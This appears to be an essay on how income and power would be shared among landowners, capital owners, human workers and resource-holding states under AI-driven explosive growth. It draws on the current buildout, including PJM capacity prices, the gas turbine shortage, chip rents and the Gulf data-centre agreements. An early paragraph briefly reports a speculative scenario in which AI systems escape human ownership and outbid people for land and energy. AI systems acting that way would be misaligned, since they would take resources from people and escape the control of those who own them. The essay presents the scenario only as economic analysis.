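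These results assume that machines replace workers perfectly and that, under competition, each input earns what it adds to output. Landowners' share of income rises only if the elasticity of substitution (σ) between land and other inputs is below one. In that case, Korinek and Stiglitz expect inventors to concentrate on raising land's productivity, and the economy grows only as fast as that productivity rises. Energy is less clearly fixed than land, because solar panels can supply more of it until the available sites run out. For most of an explosive boom, the owners of power plants would therefore earn quasi-rents.

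Korinek and Stiglitz also consider a more extreme case, in which people lose ownership of highly capable AI systems. These systems would buy energy, silicon and aluminium to make more of themselves. At first people would gain from trading with them, because the systems would mostly buy things of little interest to humans, but eventually they would outbid people for land and energy. To prevent this, the law might have to give people rights to land and energy that they could not sell. This scenario is much more speculative than the rest of the argument, and it depends mainly on who controls AI.

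### Owners of machines

Trammell and Patel expect most income to go to the owners of machines, factories and computers. They see few signs that the small share now going to natural resources will rise. Robots would stay useful as they multiplied, because a shortage of workers would no longer limit production, so the share of income going to capital would approach 100%.

They are mostly concerned with how this would affect inequality. Until now, when the rich saved heavily, the extra capital per worker lowered the return on capital and raised wages, which partly offset the rise in inequality. Full automation would remove that offset. The Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 when everyone has the same to 1 when one person has everything, is 0.42 for US income before taxes and benefits and 0.75 for US wealth. If all income came from wealth and everyone owned the same mix of assets, income would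 become as unequal as wealth. The highest income Gini on record for any country is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014.

People own very different assets. The poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in property, usually their own homes, which aren't used to make robots. The richest 1% own 54% of publicly traded shares, and the poorest half own 1%. Trammell and Patel therefore think the income figure could rise above 0.9.

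Inequality might then keep growing, because the rich tend to save more and earn higher returns. Suppose two investors both earn 30% a year, but one reinvests 90% of the income and the other 70%. Their fortunes grow by 27% and 21% a year, so the ratio between them doubles about every 14 years. If both earned 5%, doubling would take 72 years. The best returns may also be open only to large investors. Private companies, whose shares most people cannot buy, held 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now.

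One reader of the essay objected that AI systems would end up owning most of the capital because they would be best at choosing which new firms to buy. If so, the forecast would be wrong about today's rich families, though still right about machines.

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, similarly concludes that nearly all income eventually goes to the owners of computers. When computers can do all essential work, a worker earns the value of the computing needed to replace them. Restrepo finds that this is more, on average, than people earned before, but it stops rising while output keeps growing in step with computing. Landowners receive no share of income because Restrepo assumes that computing can grow without limit.

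Trammell and Patel agree with Korinek about the very long run. They expect the natural resource share to rise towards 100% once solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think it may stay low for a long time before that. If growth is explosive, that period could still be only a few decades. Solar panels could fill the land in a little over two decades, so someone now middle-aged might live to see the income move from machine owners to landowners.

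### Services that only people can provide

The economist Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, uses the term "relational sector" for the part of the economy that supplies things valued partly because a human provides them. It includes teaching, nursing, therapy, hospitality, crafts and the performing arts, and it already employs nearly 50 million Americans.

Imas expects spending to shift towards human services if machines make most goods cheap, as it has shifted before when people got richer. About 40% of American workers were on farms in 1900, compared with fewer than 2% now. Food became cheap, people could eat only so much, and they spent the savings on manufactured goods and later on services. Imas cites a 2021 study that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts to rising incomes, and the rest to changes in relative prices.

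Experiments suggest that people value human involvement for its own sake. In one, Imas and a co-author had people bid for art prints. A human-made print gained 44% in value when it was the only copy, while an AI-generated one gained 21%, apparently because bidders thought anyone could reproduce it.

Imas accepts that labour's share of income may fall and that land, energy and computing may absorb a great deal of income, but still expects the relational sector to remain a substantial part of the economy.

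Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), an essay by Trammell, shows how little it would take for human services to dominate spending. Suppose a person's satisfaction is

u = 10(1 − e^−K) + (1 − e^−L)

where K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can provide up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1. But suppose L stays at 1 while K grows. Human services then take 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5, and 99% when K is 10. By that point people have almost all the machine-made goods they could want, so one more is worth next to nothing.

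Trammell nevertheless expects labour's share to fall towards zero, mainly because people keep inventing new goods to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 might have predicted that people would have enough horses, cheese and yurts, and would spend the rest of their income on singers. Incomes have grown enormously since then, but spending on singers is still negligible because people can now buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, original Coca-Cola's share of American soft drink sales fell from over 50% in 1940 to under 20% today as competitors created new drinks.

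Forethought's essay adds that people have limited time for human services. Most people would not go back to travelling by horse even if it were free. If machines provided much better entertainment, people might not want to spend an evening with a human performer, whatever the ticket price. They could instead spend their money on other things whose supply is as fixed as that of people, such as natural beaches, historical artefacts and minerals. Mining accounts for 1.2% of American GDP, slightly more than all arts, entertainment and recreation.

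Imas replies that artisans lost out in the past because most families were too poor to pay extra for handmade goods. In a 2026 podcast hosted by Patel, Imas also distinguished people from horses. Passengers cared only about getting somewhere, so cars could replace horses completely, but a patient may care that a human delivers the diagnosis. Nobody has good data on how much customers would pay to keep a person in each kind of job.

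Trammell's argument about shares seems stronger, because centuries of rising incomes have not made performers a large part of the economy. But a small share might be enough to live on. One per cent of a world economy a hundred times larger than today's would equal everything the world produces now.

### One economy, four outcomes

The forecasts differ mainly in what they assume machine-made goods can replace. Suppose an automated economy spends 5% of its income on land, 5% on human services and 90% on machine-made goods. Output of machine-made goods then rises a hundredfold, while land and human services stay fixed. In the table, anything "hard to replace" has an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and everything else has an elasticity of 2.

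| What is hard to replace | Share of land | Share of human services | Share of machine-made goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 83% | 0.1% | 17% |
| Nothing | 0.5% | 0.5% | 99% |
| Human services | 0.1% | 83% | 17% |
| Land and human services | 46% | 46% | 8% |

Korinek's forecast matches the first row, and Trammell and Patel's matches the second. The third row is a stronger version of what Imas expects. Weil and Wilde's estimate of about two for natural resources would support the second row, but it probably overstates how easily the whole world could replace those resources.

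### When cheap goods raise the rent on land

Automation could also lower rents. Song (2026), in *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition*, asks when cheaper goods would raise the rent on something fixed, such as land for housing. In the model, people own land and a general-purpose resource. They can consume the resource directly or turn it into automated goods, and better automation yields more goods from each unit. Whatever they do not spend on automated goods, they divide between land and the resource in a fixed proportion. This gives

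pS = (β/γ)(M − qX)

- p is the rent on a unit of land and S is the amount of land, so pS is total rent.
- M is the total amount of the resource.
- q is the price of automated goods and X is the quantity people buy, so qX is total spending on them.
- β/γ is how much people spend on land for each unit of the resource they consume directly.

Total rent therefore rises only if spending on automated goods falls. Suppose M is 100, β/γ is 1, and people spend 40 on automated goods, so rent is 60. Automation then halves the price of these goods. If people buy the same quantity as before, they spend 20 and rent rises to 80. If they buy twice as much, they still spend 40 and rent stays at 60. If they buy three times as much, they spend 60 and rent falls to 40.

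How much more they buy depends on how quickly they tire of additional goods. Economists call this the curvature of demand, the percentage by which the value of one more unit falls when people have 1% more. Song proves that in an economy where everyone is identical, automation raises rent if the curvature is above one, lowers it if the curvature is below one, and leaves it unchanged at exactly one. In Trammell's formula the curvature for machine-made goods equals K, so it passes one quite early. A steady supply of new goods would keep both the curvature and the rent on land lower.

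Song applies similar reasoning to computing. Suppose the world has a fixed stock of chips, and people want only a certain amount of what the chips produce. As software improves, the same stock can meet that demand with fewer and fewer other inputs, so the rent on the chips vanishes. In Song's simulation, it falls from 64 to almost nothing. But if the chips set a hard limit on output and customers want more than that, the price stays above cost and the owners keep their rent. In the simulation, it rises from 446 to 607. So owning scarce chips doesn't guarantee lasting income. Patel cites the economist Chad Jones's finding that computing has taken a falling share of spending even as the number of transistors grew enormously, which fits the first case.

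In the model, if β equals γ, a person's share of land services is the average of their shares of purchasing power and land ownership. Someone with 2% of the purchasing power and no land would get 1% of the land services. Dividing land equally would usually make access more equal, but not if people with little land had high incomes to make up for it. In one of Song's simulations, equal redistribution created inequality where there had been none.

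Song's model has not been fitted to real data, and all of its numbers come from invented economies. The identity also assumes that people split their remaining income in a fixed proportion. The model leaves out investment and the use of land in production, both of which would matter a great deal in an economy that reinvested most of its output. It is therefore more useful for thinking about land for homes and beaches than about land for solar farms.

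### Why high rents need not mean high land prices

A landowner can collect the rent each year or sell the land. The price a buyer will pay depends on future rents and on what the money could earn elsewhere. If next year's rent is known and rents then grow at a constant rate,

value = rent / (r − g)

where r is the interest rate and g is the growth rate of rent. A plot that pays $100 next year, with rent growing 2% a year and interest at 5%, is worth 100/0.03, or about $3,333. If explosive growth raised the growth of rent to 30% and the interest rate to 35%, the same plot would be worth 100/0.05, or $2,000. Its price would drop by 40% even though its rent was about to soar.

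Interest rates would probably rise by more than the growth rate, because savers who expect to be far richer next year need a large reward to put off consumption. With Korinek and Suh's parameters, the interest rate equals 4% plus twice the growth rate, which is 8% when growth is 2% and 64% when growth is 30%. The plot's value would therefore fall from $1,667 to $294. Trammell and Patel mention that share prices might fall for the same reason, even as dividends rose.

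In the example with 35% interest, the rent would reach $371 after five years and the plot would be worth over $7,400. An owner who did not sell would earn 35% a year, the same as an investor in robots. Land would bring unusual gains only to people who bought it before others realised how fast, or for how long, its rent would grow.

The price of land during a boom also depends heavily on rents after the boom ends. Suppose rent grows by 30% a year for 20 years with interest at 35%, after which growth returns to 2% and interest to 5%. The plot would then be worth about $2,600 today, and about 60% of that would come from rents after the boom. Buying land early in an explosion would therefore be largely a bet on rents after growth had slowed.

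### Hotelling's rule

Owners of oil and ore face a different choice, because these resources earn nothing until somebody extracts them. Suppose a barrel sells for $70 and costs $40 to pump, leaving a margin of $30. The owner can pump it now and invest the $30, or leave it in the ground and sell it later. With interest at 5%, waiting a year makes sense only if the margin will be at least $31.50. If owners expect less, they pump more now, which lowers today's price and leaves less oil for later. They stop increasing current pumping when they expect the margin to rise at the rate of interest, because waiting then earns as much as selling. The economist Harold Hotelling worked out this rule in 1931.

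A jump in interest rates would therefore push owners to extract sooner. With interest at 35%, the same owner would need to expect a margin of $40.50 next year to wait. The effect grows over longer periods. A barrel that will have a margin of $200 in 20 years is worth about $75 today at 5% interest, and about 50 cents at 35%. Owners would have almost no reason to save oil for the distant future, which would hurt the people who would have bought it then.

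Two things could weaken this. Explosive growth would raise demand, so owners might expect margins to rise by 35% a year and be willing to delay extraction. Wells and mines are also expensive to build, and high interest rates discourage investments that take years to pay off, so extraction might even slow at first.

The rule also describes the past poorly. Stuermer and Schwerhoff (2019), in *Non-Renewable Resources, Technological Change and Endogenous Growth*, note that standard theory implies rising prices and falling production, but that historical trends contradict this. The flat metal prices that Hassler and colleagues found are an example. The main reason is probably that exploration and better mining methods kept adding to the stock that owners could sell, whereas Hotelling assumed a fixed stock. Higher interest rates should still encourage owners to sell sooner, but this effect may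 be small compared with those of new discoveries and surging demand.

### What housing and commodity booms did to income shares

Nobody has observed an automated economy, but scarce inputs have taken a rising share of income before. Rognlie (2015), in *Deciphering the Fall and Rise in the Net Capital Share*, studied the seven largest advanced economies between 1948 and 2010. Capital's share of income, after depreciation, rose moderately, and all of the long-run increase came from housing. Capital income from housing rose from about 3% of total income to 9%, while capital income from the rest of the private sector fell from 23% to 20%.

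Rognlie argues against the idea that capital's share of income rises because people accumulate more capital. That would require machines to replace workers more easily than most studies find. The data fit better with the explanation that land became scarcer and homes more expensive to build. People cut back on housing by less than its price rose, so they spent a larger share of their income on it. Outside housing, most of the changes in capital's share came from firms' markups over cost, which are closer to monopoly profit than to a return on machines.

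Some of the income from housing is an ordinary return on the buildings. But *No Price Like Home* (Knoll, Schularick and Steger, 2017) shows that higher land prices explain about 80% of the strong rise in inflation-adjusted house prices in 14 advanced economies since the Second World War. Those house prices had been about the same in the mid-twentieth century as in the nineteenth.

This is the best historical evidence that growth can raise landowners' income, and it happened while Eden and Kuruc's share for farmland, minerals and fuels stayed flat. The right to live in particular places became scarce. Automation might not continue the trend, because many of those places are valuable for being close to jobs.

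Commodity booms can quickly shift income towards resource owners. *The Natural Resource Boom and the Uneven Fall of the Labor Share* (Dávila, Fernández and Zuleta, 2021) examines 47 countries between 1995 and 2010, when China's industrial growth drove up oil and metal prices. The share of income going to natural resources rose by 11.8%, more than that of any other input, while labour's share fell by 5.2%. By comparing countries that were more and less exposed to Chinese demand, the paper estimates that the boom explains about a quarter of the worldwide fall in labour's share during the 2000s.

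The losers were mainly skilled workers and the owners of machines and buildings. Dávila and colleagues attribute this to Dutch disease, in which resource income increases spending on things that a country cannot import, such as haircuts and building work, and draws workers and capital away from exporting industries, which employ more skills and machinery. Unskilled labour's share of income fell a great deal over the period, but the boom does not seem to have caused this. An AI boom that pushed up copper and energy prices could have similar effects in resource-exporting countries, though under full automation workers would have little wage income to lose.

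Earlier commodity booms did not last. The high resource rents of 1980 had mostly disappeared by 1998, after high prices had brought new oil fields into production and led buyers to use less. Mine owners in an AI boom could expect their rents to fall in the same way, unless demand kept growing faster than new mines could increase supply.

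## Scarcity rents in the present AI building boom

The AI boom has sharply raised demand for power plants, gas turbines, sites with a grid connection, and advanced chips. It is only a small test of the theory, because people still do most of the building, but it shows which prices rise first, who collects the money, and how quickly other firms add supply.

### The scale of the boom

Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, estimates that an AI campus drawing one gigawatt (GW), roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor, costs about $41 billion. He expects American developers to complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. The buildout would take about $10.3 trillion of investment between 2025 and 2032, or 3.63% of GDP a year, a larger share than in the American canal, railway, electrification, highway or telecoms booms. Columbia Business School reported an earlier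 estimate of his of 2.8%.

Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and over $400 billion in 2025. Van Nieuwerburgh cites projections of more than $800 billion for 2026, which would exceed their combined operating cash flow for the first time. If these projections hold, spending on one kind of capital can double in a year even today, though higher prices presumably account for some of the increase.

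Data centres used only about 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, according to International Energy Agency figures that Kim and colleagues cite, but their use had been growing by 12% a year. In Kim and colleagues' baseline, American AI data centres use 420 billion kWh in 2030, or 48 GW running constantly. Van Nieuwerburgh's figure of 183 GW for 2032 is nearly four times as high, and that capacity would use about as much electricity as all American homes. Either developers will cancel many of these projects or the baseline is much too low.

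### Capacity prices in the largest American grid

The clearest price record comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for 67 million people in all or parts of 13 states and Washington, DC. PJM pays power plants for the electricity they generate, plus a capacity price for being available when demand peaks. It sets the capacity price by auction, normally three years ahead, and every winning plant receives the same price. The table uses results from PJM's *2028/2029 Base Residual Auction Report* (2026).

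| Delivery year | Price per megawatt per day | Capacity bought | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | $29 | 147 GW | $2.2 billion |
| 2025/26 | $270 | 136 GW | $14.7 billion |
| 2026/27 | $329 (price cap) | 134 GW | $16.1 billion |
| 2027/28 | $333 (price cap) | 134 GW | $16.4 billion |
| 2028/29 | $325 (price cap) | 138 GW | $16.4 billion |

Capacity fell after 2024/25 partly because PJM began to credit plants with less of their nominal output. An old plant that PJM credits with 1,000 megawatts (MW) would earn about $11 million for 2024/25 and $119 million for 2028/29. Its owner did nothing to earn the difference, like the owners of plot A in the example of Ricardo's theory.

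New supply has barely responded so far. The July 2026 auction, for 2028/29, attracted only 525 MW from new plants and upgrades to existing ones, or 0.4% of the total, down from 774 MW in the previous auction. PJM fell 6.8 GW short of its target. When PJM simulated the auction without the price cap, the price rose to $555 and the total payment rose by $13.3 billion to $29.7 billion, but PJM obtained only 77 MW more. Owners might have made different offers, however, if there had never been a cap.

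*An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (Lahvis, Kogishi and colleagues, 2026), a report for New Jersey's utility regulator, cites a similar comparison by PJM's independent market monitor. In the 2026/27 auction, new large customers, mostly data centres, raised the total payment for capacity by 82.1% but the amount supplied by only 0.7%, which implies a price increase of about 80%.

Data centres have little reason to use less power when the price rises. At $325 per MW per day, capacity for a one-gigawatt campus costs about $119 million a year, or 0.3% of what the campus cost to build. This is a real example of the problem Baqaee and Farhi described, in which buyers cannot do without an input that makes up a tiny share of their costs.

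Power supply is slow to expand partly because new plants wait years for a grid connection. Lahvis and colleagues cite a 2026 study which found that gas projects took an average of 7.4 years to get from applying to PJM to signing a connection agreement. An economy growing 30% a year would become seven times as large in that time. Data centres can open in two to three years, while planning and permits alone take at least three and a half years for a gas or nuclear plant, and two to eight for solar, wind or batteries. Among developers who asked PJM for extensions between 2023 and 2025, 29% cited local or state permits and 23% cited supply chains.

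PJM now studies applications in groups and requires larger deposits, which discourages speculative projects. In the first round under the new rules, developers applied to connect 811 projects with about 220 GW of capacity, more than the region's peak demand of 156 GW. They will probably never build many of these projects, but the high price has at least attracted their interest.

### Gas turbines

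Three companies, Mitsubishi, GE Vernova and Siemens, make most of the world's large gas turbines. According to a Wood Mackenzie report that Lahvis and colleagues cite, orders had reached 110 GW by the end of 2025, but factories could make only 60 to 70 GW. Efficient gas plants due to open in 2026 and 2027 cost between $1,116 and $1,427 per kilowatt of capacity. By early 2026, some estimates for new projects were around $3,000 per kilowatt.

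Part of this increase reflects more expensive materials, components and labour, so not all of it is a quasi-rent, meaning income that lasts only until more supply arrives. But turbine makers also charge fees to reserve a place in the queue and higher prices for early delivery, and these are almost entirely quasi-rents.

A new gas plant used to take 40 to 54 months from start to finish and now often takes 60 or more. Turbine makers plan to expand, but cautiously, because they overinvested in past booms and do not know how long this one will last. Their caution is reasonable, since a factory that opened just as orders collapsed would lose money for years, but it also keeps prices high for longer.

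Data-centre owners can outbid most other customers for gas turbines. At $3,000 per kilowatt, a gas plant for a one-gigawatt campus costs $3 billion, which adds about 7% to the campus's $41 billion cost. Lahvis and colleagues also cite research on Vietnam and the Philippines, where buyers have no such project to spread the cost over and the turbine shortage has made plans to import gas for power harder to carry out.

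### Land that already has power

Van Nieuwerburgh argues that access to power, transmission lines and suitable sites now matters as much to the expansion of AI as better models and chips. The price a developer would pay for a site with a grid connection depends mostly on how much time the connection saves.

Suppose a one-gigawatt campus would earn 5% a year on its $41 billion investment after covering all its costs, including the cost of capital. Opening a year sooner would be worth about $2 billion, so the developer could pay up to $4 million more per acre for a 500-acre site that made this possible. That is over 4,000 times the price of Montana pasture. If the campus only broke even, the developer would have no reason to pay extra for the earlier opening.

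Whoever owned the site when power became scarce would collect this premium. Like the premium on other well-connected sites, most of it should fade once developers can get power elsewhere just as quickly. Some could last where the site also has permission to build and neighbouring towns have voted to refuse data centres.

### Chips and memory

Much more of the spending goes to chips than to power. Van Nieuwerburgh's representative 200 MW campus costs $8.2 billion, made up of $5.6 billion for computing equipment, $2.2 billion for the building and $0.4 billion for additional power infrastructure. It holds about 1,170 racks of Nvidia processors at roughly $4 million each.

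Rastogi (2026) writes in *The Battle for the Spoils of Intelligence, Part II* that makers of chips and memory have collected the largest share of the AI surplus so far, while owners of power plants and turbines have collected a growing share. New chip plants take two to four years to open. Part of the chip makers' income should fade as they do, but any monopoly profit would remain if the same firms owned the new plants.

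Rivals are now trying to take some of that profit. OpenAI is designing its own chips with Broadcom, enough for 10 GW of capacity. It has also agreed to deploy 6 GW of AMD's chips in return for warrants (rights to buy shares) on about a tenth of AMD. AMD presumably offered so large a stake because it expects the chip market to stay very profitable. But the two deals equal only about 9% of the planned 183 GW, and the new chips will need space in the same few advanced factories.

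### What older chips are worth

An older AI chip earns its owner a scarcity rent only while newer chips are scarce. During a shortage, customers will pay well for a three-year-old chip, but once enough new ones arrive, its rental price should fall towards the cost of running it.

Large technology companies write off their servers over five to six years. Rastogi reports that critics, including the investor Michael Burry, think that a leading chip stays profitable for only two or three years and that the industry will understate its depreciation by about $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Amazon shortened the assumed life of some of its servers from six years to five, while Meta lengthened the assumed life of its servers to five and a half.

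The equipment in a one-gigawatt campus costs about $28 billion, or $4.7 billion a year if it lasts six years and $11.2 billion a year if it lasts two and a half. The $6.5 billion difference is more than 50 times the campus's yearly capacity payment at PJM's price. Shortening the chips' life this much would therefore cost the owner more than even a very large increase in the price of power.

Rastogi also reports that getting work of the same quality from an AI model becomes about 40 times cheaper each year. Customers therefore pay less for each piece of work an old chip does, but better software also lets the chip do more work. The owner gains only if demand grows fast enough to use the extra output, as in Song's model, where rent on a fixed stock of chips can either rise or vanish. Published rental prices for chips two or three years old would be better evidence than the companies' accounts.

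### A queue or a fixed limit

The boom would support the idea that fixed factors limit growth if prices stayed high for many years and supply still did not increase. Two years of high prices cannot show that, because the supply of nearly everything is hard to expand in two years. A premium for early delivery suggests a queue rather than a fixed supply. Buyers pay turbine makers extra for an early slot because they expect that they could get the same turbine later if they waited.

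| Scarce input | Who collects the extra income | Time needed for new supply | Likely kind of income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating capacity in PJM | Owners of existing power plants | Over 7 years to a connection agreement under the old rules, then construction | Quasi-rent, prolonged by slow approvals |
| Gas turbines | Three large makers | 5 years or more for a complete plant | Quasi-rent |
| Land with power | Whoever owned the site before demand rose | As long as a new grid connection | Mostly quasi-rent, lasting where permission stays scarce |
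| Advanced chips and memory | A few chip and memory makers | 2 to 4 years for a plant | Quasi-rent and monopoly profit |
| Older AI chips | Cloud companies and other owners | Until enough newer chips arrive | Short-lived quasi-rent |

Nothing in the table is a natural resource. Builders have run short of machines, connections and permits well before sunlight, land area or metal. This fits the view that rate limits come first. It is also mildly reassuring about level limits, although nobody would expect to reach those at this scale.

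The present boom is less reassuring about how fast power supply can grow. The grid operator PJM forecasts that its summer peak will grow from 156 GW in 2026 to 183 GW in 2030, only 4% a year, and its system is already under strain. An economy doubling every year would need a completely different way of adding power. Robots could relieve the labour shortage in turbine factories and on building sites, but they would help much less with the permits and reviews that cause much of the delay. If those steps never got faster, owners of existing capacity could earn quasi-rents for as long as the boom lasted.

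### Whether the shortage is real

Some analysts blame PJM's rules more than physical scarcity. *Full of Cold Air* (Boswall, Knuhtsen and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, describes a reconstruction of the model that PJM uses to decide how much capacity to buy, and estimates that errors in PJM's model cost customers $12 billion between 2025 and 2027. SemiAnalysis sells its own energy model to clients, so it has an interest in finding fault with PJM's, but the criticism is plausible.

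It also doesn't contradict the market monitor, who blames data centres. When supply hardly responds to price, a few gigawatts more or less can change the price several-fold. Removing the data centres would have lowered the bill greatly, and correcting the model might have done so too. The two estimates overlap, so adding them together would count some of the savings twice.

The demand forecasts may be inflated too. RTO Insider reports that developers request power in several places at once because requests cost little, and cites a former Google executive who thought there could be five to ten times as many requests as data centres. Customers pay for this forecast demand through the auctions. According to Utility Dive, data centres accounted for $6.5 billion of the cost of the December 2025 auction, and $6.2 billion of that was for centres not yet built.

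PJM had planned a special purchase of about 6,800 MW to fill the shortfall. In November, *PJM’s revised data center backstop procurement plan reduces utility risks* (Howland, 2026) reported that, after utilities cut their forecasts, the purchase could shrink to as little as 630 MW. *PJM urged to delay base capacity auction* (Howland, 2026) reported the same month that consumer advocates and the market monitor wanted PJM to postpone its December auction until it had removed data centres from the forecast.

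A shortage that shrinks by 90% when utilities revise their forecasts is poor evidence of a physical limit. Still, some of the demand is real. In summer 2025, demand was 14% above forecast in the Chicago area and 12% above in Dominion's territory, which includes the data-centre cluster in northern Virginia. In three other areas, none of the large new customers in the forecast appeared.

The price cap probably also makes the shortage last longer. Before updating its construction cost estimates, PJM estimated that a new gas plant needs $663 to $813 per MW per day in its first year. Even after accounting for income from electricity sales, Brattle, a consulting firm, estimated that a new plant could need a capacity price of $500 or more. At a cap of $325, existing owners receive far more than they did in 2024/25, while many new projects lose money. A higher cap might not fix this on its own, because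 each auction sets the price for a single year and a gas plant has to earn its cost back over decades.

Companies may also be building too much. Rastogi reports that OpenAI expects to spend about $278 billion more than it takes in between 2026 and 2030, while its yearly revenue grows from $36 billion to $350 billion. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion in September 2026, and Anthropic's was more than $65 billion by the end of July. Both are growing very fast, but their sum is only about a seventh of what the five large companies are investing this year. If demand fell short, today's quasi-rents would become losses, mainly for owners of chips. A twenty-year power contract or a grid connection would keep its value much longer than chips would.

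### Who pays

Everyone who buys electricity in the region pays the higher capacity price, not only the new customers who caused the increase. The market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of the $63.6 billion from the last four auctions to data centres, according to Utility Dive's *Data centers drove $6.3B in PJM capacity auction costs* (2026). Spread over 67 million people, that is about $110 per person per delivery year. Households pay less than this directly, because businesses and data centres pay part of it and some suppliers had already bought capacity at other prices.

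Most of this money goes to owners of existing power plants. According to Utility Dive, the president of the Ohio Manufacturers' Association complained that customers were "overpaying the same legacy plants" when they should be paying for new ones.

Average electricity bills in New Jersey were 17% to 20% higher in 2025 than in 2024, and capacity prices explain only part of the increase. Howland (2026), in *Data center load made up 9% of PJM wholesale costs*, reports that wholesale power costs in PJM rose 46% to $56.7 billion in the first part of 2026. Data center load made up about $5 billion of that total, while the increase was about $18 billion, so most of the rise must have had other causes.

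In March 2026, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other companies pledged at the White House to protect consumers from price rises due to data centres. Joseph Bowring, who heads the firm that monitors PJM's market, says the companies cannot keep this pledge under PJM's current rules, because one auction sets the price for everyone. Bowring's firm proposes that data centres arrange their own power plants, or buy capacity in a separate auction under 15-year contracts. Data centres would then pay the scarcity price themselves, and developers of new plants would get the long-term income they need to build.

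In September, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission only partly approved PJM's special purchase because of concerns about how PJM would divide the cost. PJM filed a revised plan on 29 October. Under that plan, PJM would open bidding on 1 March 2027 and name the winners on 10 May, according to Marcellus Drilling News' *PJM Fixes Data Center Power Auction, Aims for March 2027 Restart* (2026).

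## How resource rents could shift power among states and firms

The owners of old power plants in PJM earn more because their customers cannot quickly get power from new ones. A supplier whose customers have no quick alternative can also ask for things other than money. A government that controls a scarce metal can ask for lower tariffs, and one that controls the best chips can ask a buyer to stop dealing with a rival.

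### Bargaining power and replacement time

Suppose a factory earns $10 million a month and needs a part that costs $100,000 a month. Only one firm makes the part, and a new supplier would need six months to start deliveries. If deliveries stopped, the factory would lose $60 million while the supplier lost $600,000 in sales, so the factory would accept almost any demand that cost it less than $60 million. If another firm could deliver within a week, the factory would lose only about $2.3 million. A six-month stockpile would remove the threat.

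The supplier's power therefore depends on how long the part takes to replace, and hardly at all on its price. Using that power also tends to make it end sooner, because frightened customers start paying for a second source.

The faster an economy is growing, the more it loses when a missing input stops growth. If growth stops for a year, an economy that would have grown 3% ends up about 3% smaller than it would have been, while one that would have grown at a continuous rate of 0.8 per year ends up 55% smaller. Robots could build a replacement refinery faster than people can, but unless replacement times shrank as much as growth sped up, the holder of the missing input would have more power than today.

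Oil exporters were very powerful in this way in the 1970s but much weaker by the mid-1980s. Copper producers might keep their power for longer because new mines take so long to open, though buyers can switch to aluminium sooner than that.

States with advanced chips may keep their advantage for longer than it takes a rival to build a chip plant, because the rival would also have to copy ASML's lithography machines and the work of many specialised suppliers.

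Firms can also control bottlenecks, such as a place in the queue for a gas turbine, a site with a grid connection or a long-term power contract, but they usually need a government's permission to use them. A government that can block a sale can claim part of the seller's rent. In August 2025, for example, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences.

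### Why poorer countries might stop catching up

For about 75 years, poorer countries have on average grown faster than rich ones. Trammell and Patel attribute this to underused labour. A poor country could import machines and methods, and its workers soon produced much more. Under full automation, a large workforce would no longer be a reason to bring in machines. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to its starting capital per person.

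If one country has $300,000 of capital per person and another has $15,000, and both reinvest the same fraction of their income at the same return, the ratio stays at 20 to 1 however fast they grow. The poorer country could still become far richer, but it could close the gap only by reinvesting a larger fraction of its income or earning a higher return than the richer country.

Trammell and Patel say that countries with the natural resources an automated economy needs most may be an exception. They doubt these resources would help much, since natural resources now earn about 5% of world income. Even if the poorest countries owned all of them, they probably wouldn't receive more than that share for a long time. The World Inequality Report put the poorest half of the world's people at about 8.5% of income and 2% of wealth in 2021. If income came to follow wealth, owning every mine, well and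 field would give them about 7% of income, less than they have now. In practice they would get less, because foreigners own much of the natural resources in developing countries, including about half of South Africa's.

This argument applies to income and may not hold for output. Investors might cover a sunny country with solar farms and robot factories, which would raise its output enormously while most of the profit went abroad. Its government could tax the investors, but only up to the point where they preferred to build elsewhere.

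The 5% ceiling would also rise if suitable sites ran short. Deserts would then be among the most valuable property on Earth, and some of the states that own them, such as Chad, Niger and Sudan, are among the poorest. This seems to me the strongest case for a large shift of power towards resource owners, but the shortage would come late in the boom, and the case assumes those states would still control the land.

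### The Gulf data-centre agreements

The Gulf states are the main test so far of whether energy can secure a country a place in the AI economy. Trammell and Patel note that American firms build data centres there for the oil, not the workers. In May 2025 the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, which the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes as the largest such deployment outside the United States. The Emirati company G42 leads the project. The first stage, Stargate UAE, is a one-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion, with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank as partners.

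The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for access to Nvidia's chips and other advanced American technology, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). These terms suggest that chips were scarcer than power. The UAE had no comparable alternative to Nvidia, while developers can find power in Texas or elsewhere, although bans and slow grid connections in the United States improve the Gulf's position.

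Selling power would not make the UAE much richer either. A one-gigawatt campus running constantly uses 8.8 billion kWh a year. If the UAE earned $20 per megawatt-hour above its costs, that would bring in $175 million a year, or about 0.4% of what Van Nieuwerburgh estimates such a campus costs to build. The full five-gigawatt campus would bring in less than $900 million a year, in an economy of over $500 billion. Yet it could use power equal to a quarter of the country's present demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

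The Gulf states appear to know that owning the machines pays better than supplying the resources they run on. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, joined BlackRock and others to buy Aligned, an American data-centre firm, at a valuation of $40 billion including debt. Rahman (2026), in *BlackRock-MGX consortium commits $5bn for Aligned Data Centres after closing acquisition*, reports that the group then committed another $5 billion to it.

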